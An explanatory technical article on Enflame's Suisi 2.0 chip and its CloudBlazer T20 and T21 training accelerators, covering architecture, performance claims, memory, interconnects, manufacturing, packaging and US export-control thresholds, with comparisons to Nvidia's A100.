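# Enflame's CloudBlazer T20 and T21 AI training accelerators and their Suisi 2.0 chip

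## What are the CloudBlazer T20 and T21?

The CloudBlazer T20 and T21 are accelerators for training neural networks in data centres. Enflame, a chip designer in Shanghai, launched them in July 2021. Each uses the Suisi 2.0 processor and draws 300 watts. The T20 is a card for a standard server slot, while the T21 is a module that sits on a baseboard with other modules.

Most of the reliable information about the T20 and T21 comes from Enflame (燧原科技) itself, especially the prospectus it filed with the Shanghai Stock Exchange in April 2026, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*. Although the prospectus is the company's own account, securities law penalises false statements in it, which is a good reason to prefer it to online hardware listings.

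### What a training accelerator does

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. A training program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the outputs, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter affected that error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. It then repeats these steps with the next batch, often for many thousands of rounds. Inference is the use of the trained network to produce outputs, without changing its parameters.

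Almost all of this arithmetic is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a table of about 16.8 million parameters, and each output is a sum of 4,096 products. For a batch of 4,096 examples, the forward pass takes roughly 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³, counting a multiplication and an addition for every product), and the backward pass takes about twice as many. No output in the layer depends on another, so a chip with thousands of small multipliers can compute them in parallel. An accelerator is a chip of this kind with its own memory, on a board that plugs into a server. The server's ordinary processor runs the program and sends the heavy arithmetic to the accelerator.

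The multipliers do nothing useful while they wait for data, so memory speed matters too. In the example, the chip can read each parameter once and use it for a batch of 4,096 examples, so arithmetic speed is the limit. With a single example, it must still read all 16.8 million parameters but performs only two operations with each, so memory speed is the limit. Enflame makes the same distinction in its written answers to the stock exchange, 燧原科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市申请文件的审核问询函之回复报告* (2026). The load falls on the arithmetic units when a language model reads a prompt, and on the memory when it produces the reply piece by piece.

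Training also takes a lot of memory. Adam, a common training method, keeps four numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient (how the error changes when the parameter changes) and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a network with a billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes, plus space for intermediate results. Inference at the same precision needs four gigabytes for the parameters.

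Training on one card would usually take far too long, so jobs run on many cards at once. In the simplest arrangement, every card holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the batch. The cards must then average their gradients before the next round can begin. For the billion-parameter network, each card produces four gigabytes of gradients every round, and slow links between the cards would again leave the multipliers idle.

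Training and inference therefore require different hardware. In its reply to the exchange, Enflame says a training card should be as fast as possible at a tolerable cost, with high-end stacked memory, fast links, very few failures and software complete enough for customers to develop new models on their own. An inference card should be fast enough for its job and otherwise as cheap as possible. It can often use ordinary memory chips, and fast links matter much less unless the model has more than about 100 billion parameters. Enflame was writing about the large language models of 2026, but its 2021 products were already divided this way.

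### Number formats and TFLOPS

Chip makers state speed in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation: a sign, an exponent that sets the size, and a fraction that holds the digits. A shorter fraction needs a smaller multiplier circuit, so designers can fit more multipliers into the same area, and shorter numbers also take less time to move. The three formats that matter most for the T20 and T21 differ only in the fraction:

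| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | How it stores one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.33333334 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.33325195 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.33398438 |

With the sign bit, the three formats take up 32, 19 and 16 bits. Their exponents are the same length, so they cover about the same wide range of numbers, and neural networks usually tolerate the loss of digits well. TF32 is a compromise that Nvidia introduced in 2020, in which programs keep their numbers in memory as FP32 and the chip shortens them only for multiplication. Inference can often use even fewer bits, with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), for which makers quote speeds in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second.

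A TFLOPS figure therefore means little without its format. 环球网's *燧原科技“邃思2.0”再获“中国芯•年度重大创新突破产品”殊荣* (2021), a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, gives Suisi 2.0 a peak of 40 TFLOPS in FP32 and 160 TFLOPS in TF32. At those rates, the 137 billion operations in the example would take 3.4 milliseconds in FP32 and 0.86 milliseconds in TF32. "Peak" means that every multiplier works on every tick of the chip's clock, and real training runs fall short of that.

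### Enflame and its five chips

Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin founded Enflame in March 2018. Both were former executives of AMD, the American processor company, according to the industry analyst Peddie in *Enflame/Suiyuan AI processor chip*. Enflame has always been a fabless company. Its engineers design the chips, a foundry makes the wafers, and other contractors package the chips, test them and mount them on boards. Enflame sells cards, modules and whole cabinets of servers under the name POD, but not bare chips. Tencent, the Chinese internet group, is both a shareholder and a major customer. Enflame's shares have traded in Shanghai since September 2026.

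In its prospectus Enflame lists five chips in four generations:

| Chip | Year | Products | Purpose | Form and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suisi 1.0 | 2019 | T1x | Training | PCIe card or OAM module, 225–300 W |
| Suisi 1.0 | 2019 | i1x | Inference | PCIe card, 150 W |
| Suisi 2.0 | 2021 | T2x | Training | PCIe card or OAM module, 300 W |
| Suisi 2.5 | 2021 | i2x | Inference | PCIe card, 150 W |
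| Suisi 320 | 2024 | S60 | Inference | PCIe card, 300 W |
| Suisi 400 | 2025 | L600 | Both | OAM module, 700 W |

Enflame's first chip had to handle both training and inference, but the second generation had a separate chip for each. In its reply to the exchange, Enflame describes Suisi 2.0 as a small-scale exploration of the training market and Suisi 2.5 as a chip for inference on a commercial scale. Both were for what the company calls traditional AI models, the comparatively small vision and language networks that came before today's large language models. Enflame says it pushed its inference products forward quickly because training is harder to get right and inference sells sooner, and it meant to use the income from inference to support training.

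That account has five years of hindsight, and "exploration" is much more modest than the coverage in 2021, when 环球网 described links that could join thousands of T20 cards. None of the later chips in the prospectus is for training only. The third generation consists of an inference chip alone, and the fourth uses one chip for both training and inference.

### The names

Three of Enflame's Chinese names contain the syllable *sui*, which probably explains some of the confusion in English. The company is Suiyuan (燧原), its chips are Suisi (邃思), and its cards and systems are Yunsui (云燧). The company and card names share the character 燧, which refers to making fire. The chip name uses 邃, meaning "deep", and Suisi translates roughly as "deep thought".

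The English names follow these meanings more than the sounds of the Chinese names. The company is Enflame, the chip is the DTU (Deep Thinking Unit), and the cards are CloudBlazer. Suisi 1.0 and DTU 1.0 are therefore the same chip, and the Yunsui T20 and CloudBlazer T20 are the same card. Enflame (2021), a set of slides for the chip-design conference Hot Chips, shows 云燧 and CloudBlazer side by side on the page for the first-generation cards.

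CloudBlazer is a brand that covers inference cards and cabinets as well as training accelerators. In a product name, the letter shows the purpose, T for training or i for inference, and the digits show the generation. The prospectus uses "T2x" for the series that includes the T20 and T21.

English-language writers have added to the confusion. Peddie mentions a "Suisi 3.0" from 2023, but Enflame lists no chip of that name, and its third-generation chip, Suisi 320, dates from 2024. ServeTheHome, a server hardware site, used both "DTU" and "GPU" in its report on the Hot Chips talk. A GPU is a graphics processor that can also run other kinds of program, whereas Enflame classes its chips as a domain-specific architecture, meaning hardware specialised for one field, in this case AI. Enflame also uses two terms that differ by one letter, GCU-CARA for the compute architecture of the whole chip and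 GCU-CARE for the computing unit inside it.

### The launch in 2021

Suisi 2.0 came out in July 2021. That December it won the top award at the "China Chip" industry conference in Zhuhai. 环球网 reported that 217 companies had entered 319 products. Suisi 1.0 had won the same award a year earlier.

According to the report, the new chip has 1.6 times the FP32 speed of Suisi 1.0, four times the memory, 3.5 times the memory bandwidth and 1.5 times the link bandwidth. The Chinese wording leaves some doubt about whether the figures rose to these multiples or by them. Link bandwidth rose to 1.5 times its earlier level, since Enflame's slides list 200 gigabytes per second for a first-generation card and 环球网 lists 300 for the new chip. All these multiples compare Enflame's own chips, so they show progress between generations but not how the new chip compares with rivals.

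Suisi 2.5 followed in December and completed the second generation. Zhang, then chief operating officer, presented the two chips as a joint offering for training and inference, and described three generations of chips in five years as the way to catch up with the world's leading products.

### How the T20 and T21 differ

The product table in Enflame's prospectus groups the two models as the T2x series, which draws 300 watts and comes as PCIe cards and OAM modules. They can be cooled by air or by cold plates, which are metal plates that carry heat from the chip into a liquid. *大模型“混战”* (马 and 钱, 2023), a report from a trade fair, lists Enflame's exhibits as the "training accelerator card" T20 and the "training OAM module" T21. The prospectus's glossary defines a card as a board for a PCIe slot, so the T20 is the PCIe version and the T21 is the OAM version. The first generation was split the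 same way, with the T10 as the PCIe version and the T11 as the OAM version.

The T20 is the easier of the two to install because it uses PCIe, the standard expansion slot found in nearly every server. But a PCIe slot mainly connects a card to the server's processor, and training needs fast connections between cards. In the first generation, Enflame added these with an extra board and cables, which joined eight cards inside a server.

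OAM stands for OCP Accelerator Module, after the Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share server designs. Intel's *Habana Deep Learning Solutions Support OCP OAM Specification* explains that deep learning needs several processors with many fast links between them. A common module shape lets chips from different makers work in compatible systems. The modules sit on a baseboard that wires them together. According to Enflame, this avoids the signal losses of PCIe connectors and lets the links reach their full bandwidth. The engineering reasoning is sound, but Enflame doesn't support it with a measured comparison of the T20 and T21.

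Enflame's POD P2010 cabinet holds 32 T20 cards and is air-cooled, while its POD P2000-L holds 64 T21 modules and is liquid-cooled. Enflame usually puts eight accelerators in a server, so the cabinets would hold four and eight servers respectively. The accelerators alone would give off up to 9.6 kilowatts of heat in the T20 cabinet and 19.2 in the T21 cabinet, which is probably why the denser one uses liquid cooling. Enflame quotes a power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a facility uses to the part that reaches the computers, of at most 1.25 for the T20 cabinet and 1.10 for the T21 cabinet. Cooling and other overheads therefore add at most 25 watts to every 100 watts of computing with the T20 cabinet and 10 with the T21 cabinet.

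EvoKernel's *燧原 云燧 T21*, an entry in an online hardware database, describes the T21 as a 400-watt PCIe card from 2023 with a third-generation chip. The PCIe form factor contradicts the trade-fair report, and the power and chip generation contradict the prospectus, which lists no third-generation training product.

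## How does the Suisi 2.0 chip work, and how fast is it?

*AI Compute Chip from Enflame* (Liu and Feng, 2021), the slides for the company's Hot Chips talk in August 2021, gives the most detailed description of Enflame's hardware. The slides cover only DTU 1.0, the chip before Suisi 2.0, although Enflame had launched the T20 and T21 a month earlier. The prospectus lists DTU 1.0 and Suisi 2.0 as the first and second generations of one architecture, GCU-CARA. DTU 1.0 is therefore a fair guide to how Suisi 2.0 works, though not to how many of each part it has.

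### Inside DTU 1.0

DTU 1.0 has 32 cores in four clusters of eight, and the cores in each cluster share a block of fast memory. A network on the chip connects the clusters to the PCIe interface, four links to other Enflame chips, and two stacks of HBM2 memory chips. The stacks sit beside the processor on a thin slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires, and together they deliver 512 gigabytes per second. GlobalFoundries, which made DTU 1.0, describes the same layout but calls the cores "scalable intelligent processors".

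Each core has a scalar unit, a vector unit and a tensor unit. The scalar unit handles single numbers, such as loop counters and memory addresses. The vector unit applies one operation to up to 1,024 bits at once, or 32 numbers in FP32. The tensor unit multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training.

The cores use a VLIW ("very long instruction word") design, in which the compiler (the software that translates a program for the chip) packs several operations into one long instruction. One instruction might start a matrix multiplication, apply a function to the previous result and advance a loop counter. Many processors decide which instructions to carry out at the same time as they run. Having the compiler decide in advance saves control circuitry and leaves more room for multipliers, but the chip is fast only if the compiler finds enough operations to pack, so its real speed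 depends heavily on TopsRider, Enflame's software platform, which includes the compiler.

The tensor unit contains 256 identical multiplier blocks. In each clock cycle, a block can multiply and add one pair of 32-bit numbers or four pairs of 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Liu and Feng give the chip a peak of 20 TFLOPS in FP32 and 80 TFLOPS in FP16 and BF16. The INT8 peak is also 80 trillion operations per second. The chip's 32 cores perform 16,384 FP32 operations per cycle (32 × 256 × 2), so 20 TFLOPS implies a clock speed of about 1.22 gigahertz.

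The tensor unit reduces the data a core must fetch by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. In FP32, a column of 32 and a row of 8 hold 40 numbers, or 160 bytes, and form 256 products, one for each block. If every block needed its own pair of FP32 inputs, the core would have to fetch 2,048 bytes per tick. The blocks add the products to running totals in nearby registers, then move on to the next column and row until a tile of the output is complete. The unit also accepts 16 by 16 and 8 by 32, so the compiler can choose the shape that fits the matrix best. For 16-bit inputs, the unit can keep the totals in FP32, which stops rounding errors from building up over thousands of additions.

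Another 40 engines only move data. While moving a matrix, they can cut it into tiles, pad its edges, reorder its dimensions or copy it to several places. They run independently of the cores, so an engine can fetch the next tile while a core works on the current one. The software marks the points where one has to wait for the other. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the FP32 arithmetic for a batch of 4,096 examples takes DTU 1.0 at least 6.9 milliseconds, while reading the parameters from memory takes 0.13 milliseconds, so the transfers can easily run while the cores compute.

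The chip also takes advantage of zeros in the data. ServeTheHome's *Enflame DTU 1.0 AI Compute Chip at Hot Chips 33* describes this as skipping unnecessary work, which suggests a gain in speed. The slides only show lower power use, with a core drawing about two-thirds of its normal power when half the values are zero.

### What changed in Suisi 2.0

环球网 also reports that Suisi 2.0 has an engine that can do calculations on data in transit, which looks like a development of the transfer engines in DTU 1.0. The report doesn't give the number of cores or the clock speed. With the same number of multipliers as DTU 1.0, the chip would need a 2.44-gigahertz clock to reach 40 TFLOPS. That is implausibly fast for an accelerator of that time, especially on the 12-nanometre process that Peddie gives, so Suisi 2.0 almost certainly has more multipliers, whether in more cores or in larger ones.

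The biggest gain for training probably comes from TF32, which is not among the formats listed for DTU 1.0. A program that kept its numbers in FP32 could reach at most 20 TFLOPS on that chip. On Suisi 2.0, it can do its matrix multiplications in TF32 at a claimed peak of 160 TFLOPS, eight times the FP32 peak of DTU 1.0.

Enflame's claim of a 1.6-fold gain in FP32 is harder to explain. Multiplying 20 TFLOPS by 1.6 gives 32, but the stated peak is 40, which is double. Reading the claim as an increase *by* 1.6 times gives 52, which is even further from 40.

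One possible explanation is that the chip can reach 40 TFLOPS but a card delivers only 32. Enflame had already sold an inference card that ran slower than its chip's maximum, presumably to keep it within 150 watts. 环球网 reports that Suisi 2.5 reaches 32 TFLOPS in FP32 and 256 TOPS in INT8, which are 1.8 and 3.6 times the figures for the first-generation inference product. That product must therefore have run at about 17.8 TFLOPS and 71 TOPS, both 89% of the peaks for its chip, DTU 1.0. A training card at 80% of its chip's maximum would reach 32 TFLOPS in FP32 and 128 in TF32. This is a guess, because 环球网 gives the 32 TFLOPS figure only for Suisi 2.5. Given this possibility, 40 TFLOPS in FP32 and 160 in TF32 are best treated as upper limits for the T20 and T21.

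### Memory

环球网 gives the bandwidth of Suisi 2.0 only as a multiple, 3.5 times. From a baseline of 512 gigabytes per second, that is about 1.8 terabytes per second. ServeTheHome reported "3x" from the Hot Chips talk, which would make it about 1.5 terabytes per second. The higher figure is physically plausible, since four stacks of HBM2E, the successor to HBM2, can deliver slightly more than that.

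The best evidence for memory capacity is a table of cabinets in Enflame's prospectus. It lists 1 terabyte for the POD P2010, which has 32 T20 cards, and 2 terabytes for the POD P2000-L, which has 64 T21 modules, so each accelerator has 32 gigabytes. The table calls this "storage capacity", which could mean disks, but the figures for Enflame's newest systems also rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, as one would expect of memory on the cards. Those systems have 1.15 terabytes for eight accelerators and 9.2 terabytes for the largest version, which has 64.

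Some online listings contradict Enflame's figures. AIFun and EvoKernel both list 64 gigabytes of memory, and AIFun puts the TF32 peak at 600 TFLOPS, almost four times Enflame's claim. The 64-gigabyte figure may have some basis, because Enflame claimed four times the memory of DTU 1.0. The slides omit the older chip's capacity, and ServeTheHome didn't get it either, but the new total would be 32 gigabytes if DTU 1.0 had 8 and 64 if it had 16. Enflame could have designed the chip for up to 64 gigabytes and fitted the cards with half of that.

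Training with Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter, so 32 gigabytes is enough for a network of about two billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. Larger networks have to be split across cards. In its reply to the stock exchange, Enflame acknowledges that the second generation's compute density, memory capacity and support for newer algorithms made it a poor fit for the large models that came to dominate the market in 2023.

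### Comparison with Nvidia's A100

Nvidia's A100 was the main rival to the T20 and T21 when they came out. The table compares Suisi 2.0 with DTU 1.0 and the 80-gigabyte module version of the A100. The A100's speeds and memory size come from Nvidia's datasheet, its bandwidth and power from an edition of that datasheet that also covers the 40-gigabyte models, and its link speed from Enflame's reply to the exchange. A dash means that the column's sources give no figure.

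| | DTU 1.0 | Suisi 2.0 | A100 (80 GB module) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 20 TFLOPS | 40 TFLOPS | 19.5 TFLOPS |
| TF32 | – | 160 TFLOPS | 156 TFLOPS |
| BF16 and FP16 | 80 TFLOPS | – | 312 TFLOPS |
| INT8 | 80 TOPS | – | 624 TOPS |
| Memory | – | 32 GB (T20 and T21) | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.5 TB/s | about 1.8 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Links, both directions | 200 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Power of card or module | 225–300 W | 300 W | 400 W |

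Nvidia also quotes speeds twice as high for networks in which half the parameters are zero, and the table leaves these out.

Suisi 2.0 has twice the A100's peak speed in FP32, but this advantage is limited because A100 users can switch matrix multiplications to TF32 and run them eight times as fast. In TF32, Suisi 2.0's peak is only 3% higher than the A100's, and if the T20 really runs at 128 TFLOPS, it is 18% slower than the A100. The lower power isn't a clear advantage either, since Nvidia sold the 80-gigabyte A100 as a 300-watt PCIe card with the same peak speeds.

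The A100 is probably faster in BF16 and FP16, which it runs at twice its TF32 speed. 环球网 gives no 16-bit speed for Suisi 2.0, and the prospectus's product tables give no speeds. In DTU 1.0, the 16-bit rate was four times the FP32 rate. If Suisi 2.0 kept that ratio, it would reach 160 TFLOPS in BF16, about half the speed of the A100. Many training programs already used 16-bit formats in 2021, so this gap would matter more to buyers than Suisi 2.0's lead in FP32.

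Suisi 2.0's INT8 rate is even less certain. The INT8 rate was four times the FP32 rate in DTU 1.0 and eight times in Suisi 2.5, which would put Suisi 2.0 between 160 and 320 TOPS. The A100 reaches 624 TOPS, but training rarely uses INT8.

### When memory limits the speed

A program that does fewer than about 89 TF32 operations for each byte it reads or writes cannot reach Suisi 2.0's peak speed, because it has to wait for memory. This threshold is the chip's peak TF32 speed divided by its memory bandwidth (160 ÷ 1.79). For the A100, the threshold is about 77 in TF32 and 153 in BF16.

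A layer with *n* inputs and *n* outputs performs 2*Bn*² operations on a batch of *B* examples. In the best case, the chip reads the parameters and inputs once and writes the outputs once. At four bytes per number, it moves 4(*n*² + 2*Bn*) bytes, so the number of operations per byte is:

*Bn* ÷ (2*n* + 4*B*)

For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this comes to 683 operations per byte at a batch size of 4,096, well above the threshold. It falls to the threshold of 89 at a batch size of about 196, and bandwidth limits the speed of smaller batches. With a single example, the chip does only half an operation per byte and can't exceed 0.9 TFLOPS, less than 1% of its peak. Bandwidth also limits simple steps between the layers, whatever the batch size. Adding two lists of FP32 numbers takes one operation for every 12 bytes moved, which caps the speed at 0.15 TFLOPS.

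The extra bandwidth therefore matters more than one would expect from the FP32 figures. Memory traffic limited the speed of many of these steps on DTU 1.0, and the added bandwidth should let them run up to 3.5 times as fast on the new chip, regardless of how many multipliers it has.

### Links and large clusters

Enflame's chip-to-chip link, GCU-LARE, carried 200 gigabytes per second on each DTU 1.0 card, counting both directions, with a delay of less than a microsecond. The cards formed a grid in which each row and column closed into a ring, so each card's four links connected it to four neighbours. Within a rack, cables connected the servers directly.

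ServeTheHome notes that the links are not cache-coherent. When one chip changes a number, software has to send the new value to the other chips that hold a copy. This matters little in training, where the cards exchange gradients at predictable times.

Suisi 2.0 raises the link speed to 300 gigabytes per second, or 150 each way if the two directions are equal. In the usual ring method of averaging gradients, each card sends about twice the size of the gradients. For a billion-parameter network with four gigabytes of gradients, that takes at least 53 milliseconds per round, compared with 80 on DTU 1.0 and 27 on the A100. The connections between Enflame's training cabinets are much slower. The prospectus lists two 200-gigabit connections per node, for a total of 50 gigabytes per second, so the same exchange would take at least 160 milliseconds. A large cluster loses time in every round unless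 it overlaps this traffic with computation.

Liu and Feng report how well first-generation cards scaled. The second column below compares each group with perfect scaling from a single card, and the third with perfect scaling from one eight-card server:

| Cards | Share of ideal speed, from one card | Share of ideal speed, from one server | Speed in single cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.95% | 100% | 7.4 |
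| 16 | 88.70% | 95.42% | 14.2 |
| 48 | 85.79% | 92.30% | 41.2 |
| 160 | 81.65% | 87.85% | 130.6 |

So 160 cards did the work of about 131. The 87.85% figure is higher only because its baseline already includes the losses inside the first server. Either result is respectable for a first product, but the slide omits the network and batch size, which both greatly affect scaling. For example, a network that computes for a long time between data exchanges scales well even over slow links.

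环球网 repeats Enflame's claim that Suisi 2.0's links can join "thousands" of T20 cards with excellent scaling, but it gives no measurement. In the first-generation results, efficiency fell by about two percentage points with each doubling between 16 and 160 cards. At that rate, 2,560 cards would keep about 73% of their ideal speed. Applying this rate to Suisi 2.0 is risky because faster links might raise the figure, while slower connections between cabinets or more frequent breakdowns could make it much lower. The prospectus makes a smaller claim than the launch publicity. It says Suisi 2.0 supports clusters on the scale of a thousand cards, in exactly the words it uses for Suisi 1.0.

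### Independent tests

The usual way to check such claims is MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies time the training of standard networks under common rules. *AI Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the British chip company Graphcore had published MLPerf training results by 2021. Neither Enflame's slides nor 环球网's report includes an MLPerf result for Suisi 2.0.

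The survey by Reuther and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists the first-generation T10 but not the T20 or T21, and it takes its peak speeds from published material. ServeTheHome's report on the Hot Chips talk contains no measurements of its own. Without an outside test, it is unclear how much of the claimed 160 TFLOPS a customer could use in practice.

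## Who manufactured the chip, and was it China's largest?

The American foundry GlobalFoundries probably made Suisi 2.0, on a 12-nanometre process. There is stronger evidence for the process than for the foundry. The claim that Suisi 2.0 was China's largest AI chip refers to the package, which holds the memory as well as the processor.

### The foundry

GlobalFoundries clearly made the previous chip, DTU 1.0, which was Enflame's first. In a joint announcement with Enflame, GlobalFoundries (2019) said that the chip used its 12LP process and would go into production in early 2020 at its Fab 8 in Malta, New York.

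The best evidence of who manufactured the second-generation chips concerns Suisi 2.5, the inference chip that followed Suisi 2.0 by five months. DIGITIMES's *China-based Enflame releases new-generation AI inference acceleration card* reports that Suisi 2.5 uses GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometre FinFET process. A FinFET is a transistor whose channel rises from the silicon like a fin, which lets the gate control it from three sides and reduces leakage.

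Peddie names a different foundry for Suisi 2.0 itself, the Taiwanese industry leader TSMC, also at 12 nanometres. This would be more direct evidence if reliable, but his article also mentions a Suisi 3.0 that is missing from Enflame's own list of chips.

Peddie's version would also mean that Enflame left GlobalFoundries for Suisi 2.0 and returned within months for Suisi 2.5, which has the same architecture. According to Enflame's reply to the exchange, the main development of the second generation ran from January 2020 to April 2021, so it began weeks after the announcement with GlobalFoundries. Engineers lay out a chip's logic cells, memories and interface circuits for one foundry's process, and much of that work has to be redone for another foundry, even if both call their process "12 nm". Leaving and returning is possible, but it would have cost a young company a lot of money for no obvious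 gain.

TSMC did become a supplier later. According to TechInsights' *Enflame S60 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026), TSMC made the compute die of the S60, Enflame's third-generation card, on N6NTO-HPC. That process belongs to the N6 family, which TSMC derived from its 7-nanometre process. A writer who knew this could easily have assumed that TSMC made the earlier chip too. The same mix-up might explain the online listings that give 7 nanometres for the T20 or T21. GlobalFoundries cannot have made a 7-nanometre version, because it stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018.

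There is good but circumstantial evidence that GlobalFoundries made the chip. The evidence for a 12-nanometre process is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether Peddie is right about the foundry.

### What the older process costs

"12 nm" and "7 nm" are names for generations of manufacturing, and no part of the transistor has to measure exactly that. Two Nvidia chips show what the difference means in practice. The V100 and A100 have dies of almost the same size, and TSMC made both. The first four rows come from Nvidia's published specifications:

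| | V100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm |
| Die area and transistors | 815 mm², 21.1 billion | 826 mm², 54.2 billion |
| Peak speed in FP16 | 125 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| Power of module | 300 W | 400 W |
| Transistors per mm² | 26 million | 66 million |
| Peak TFLOPS per watt | 0.42 | 0.78 |

The newer process fits about 2.5 times as many transistors into the same area. The A100 also does nearly twice as much arithmetic per watt, though some of that gain comes from Nvidia's design.

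Enflame's claim of 160 TFLOPS in TF32 at 300 watts can also be checked against the V100. TF32 and FP16 both have a 10-bit fraction, so they need multipliers of similar size. Enflame's figure is 28% higher than the FP16 figure for the V100, a 12-nanometre chip that uses the same power. That is ambitious but believable, because the V100 also has circuits for high-precision scientific computing, which the specifications of DTU 1.0 don't list.

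Without smaller transistors, Enflame had to get its extra speed from a better design and more silicon. In its reply to the exchange, Enflame said the second generation has 24 computing cores, down from 32, and twice the total computing power. Each core is therefore about 2.7 times as powerful as before, and the die is probably larger than that of DTU 1.0.

A start-up still has good reasons to accept these limits. Designing for 7 nanometres costs far more, and so do the masks, the patterned plates that a foundry uses to print the circuits. A company that sells only thousands of cards must spread those fixed costs over few units. By staying on 12 nanometres, Enflame could also reuse circuits from DTU 1.0. In the 2019 announcement, the analyst Patrick Moorhead called that chip proof that "you don't need bleeding edge and expensive processes" for demanding data-centre work. His economic point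 is sound, although it appeared in the foundry's own publicity.

DIGITIMES describes Suisi 2.5 as comparable in computing capability to 7-nanometre GPUs. That is true of its peak FP32 performance, but in INT8, which matters more for inference, it reaches 256 TOPS, less than half the A100's 624.

### How 2.5D packaging works

A conventional package holds one die on a substrate, a small circuit board with solder balls underneath. The wires in a substrate are too coarse for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because each HBM stack has 1,024 data lines. A 2.5D package therefore places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, the slice of finely wired silicon found in DTU 1.0, which sits on the substrate. It is called 2.5D to distinguish it from 3D packaging, in which the memory would sit on top of the processor.

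According to Liu and Feng's slides, DTU 1.0's interposer carries 3,600 connections, while the package has only 2,018 solder balls to link it to the card. The chip's two HBM2 stacks have 2,048 data lines in total, each running at 2 gigabits per second, for a combined 512 gigabytes per second. With so many lines, none has to be especially fast, which saves power.

Suisi 2.0 probably has four stacks of HBM2E memory, because four stacks deliver its claimed bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes per second at 3.5 gigabits per second per line, a normal rate for HBM2E. Two more stacks need a larger interposer and package, whatever the size of the processor.

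Baidu's first Kunlun chip has a similar layout. In an analysis of its packaging, TechInsights describes a processor and two HBM2 stacks on a silicon interposer, with the same 512 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth as DTU 1.0. Baidu dropped the interposer for its second-generation chip and mounted a single die directly on a wiring board.

The interposer is expensive. In 2023, when every card and module Enflame sold was second-generation, packaging and testing made up 34.71% of their cost. That is about 2,570 yuan of the average card's 7,416 yuan cost, almost as much as the 2,850 yuan for wafers and memory chips combined. Most of these were inference cards, so the average is a poor guide to the cost of the T20 and T21. The share fell to 17.17% in 2024 as Enflame moved to its third generation, which has cheaper packaging and more expensive materials.

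### "China's largest AI chip"

When Enflame launched Suisi 2.0 in July 2021, it presented the chip as the largest AI computing chip in China to date. The size quoted with that claim is 57.5 by 57.5 millimetres, or about 3,306 square millimetres.

The quoted area cannot be that of the silicon die. The machines that print circuits onto wafers expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, and an ordinary die has to fit inside it. The quoted area is almost four times as large, so it must be that of the package, including the memory stacks and the margins around them. The processor die takes up at most about a quarter of the package. The claim is plausible for packages in mid-2021, but it relies on Enflame's own statement and doesn't establish whether the die was China's largest.

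A large chip is also not necessarily fast. Much of the package does no computing, and a 12-nanometre die needs about 2.5 times the area of a 7-nanometre die for the same number of transistors. Huawei's 2019 training chip, the Ascend 910, has a 7-nanometre main die of only 456 square millimetres. It peaks at 256 TFLOPS in FP16, well above the 160 TFLOPS that Enflame claims for Suisi 2.0 in TF32.

### Foreign suppliers

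Suisi 2.0 is a Chinese design, but it depended on foreign companies at several stages, including fabrication and memory supply. The foundry was either GlobalFoundries or TSMC. The HBM2E memory also came from abroad, since its only makers in 2021 were Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Part of the memory interface probably came from abroad too. In December 2019, the Californian company Rambus (2019) announced that Enflame had chosen its HBM2 interface and controller designs for a "next-generation AI training chip". Rambus called this a repeat choice, which suggests that DTU 1.0 already contained its designs and that the new deal was for Suisi 2.0. This fits the timing, since development of Suisi 2.0 began the following month. But DTU 1.0 was launched the day after the announcement, so "next-generation" could also be marketing language for that chip.

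Chinese contractors did some of the work after fabrication. Shennan Circuits has assembled boards for Enflame since 2021, and a Suzhou subsidiary of the packaging company Tongfu Microelectronics has packaged and tested chips for it since 2022.

Enflame still depended on foreign suppliers in 2026 for some materials, design tools and wafer manufacturing, and had few alternatives, according to its prospectus. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, dominate the market for design tools, the software engineers use to lay out and check a chip. Enflame told the exchange that it faced no restrictions on supplies for its main product at the time, and that it was building up stocks and developing alternatives with Chinese manufacturers. It acknowledged that the Chinese supply chain still needed more mature technology and better yields, the share of working chips per wafer. According to the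 prospectus, Enflame planned to spend 3.3 billion of the 6 billion yuan it hoped to raise on a project that includes chips made with advanced Chinese processes.

### US export controls

The US Commerce Department began restricting AI chips by performance in October 2022, more than a year after the launch of Suisi 2.0. The rules apply to exports from the United States, and also to many chips made elsewhere, because foundries around the world use American software and equipment. A Chinese company may therefore need American permission to receive a chip it designed itself.

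The October 2022 rule applied to chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule did not cover Suisi 2.0, whatever its score, because the chip's links carry 300 gigabytes per second and a PCIe 4.0 connection adds about 64, for a total of 364.

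In October 2023, the department dropped the condition on link speed, which made the score decisive. The table applies the formula to the speeds 环球网 reported for Suisi 2.0 and to Nvidia's figure for the A100. The results are not official classifications.

| Chip and format | Peak speed | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suisi 2.0, FP32 | 40 TFLOPS | 32 | 1,280 |
| Suisi 2.0, TF32 | 160 TFLOPS | 19 | 3,040 |
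| A100, BF16 | 312 TFLOPS | 16 | 4,992 |

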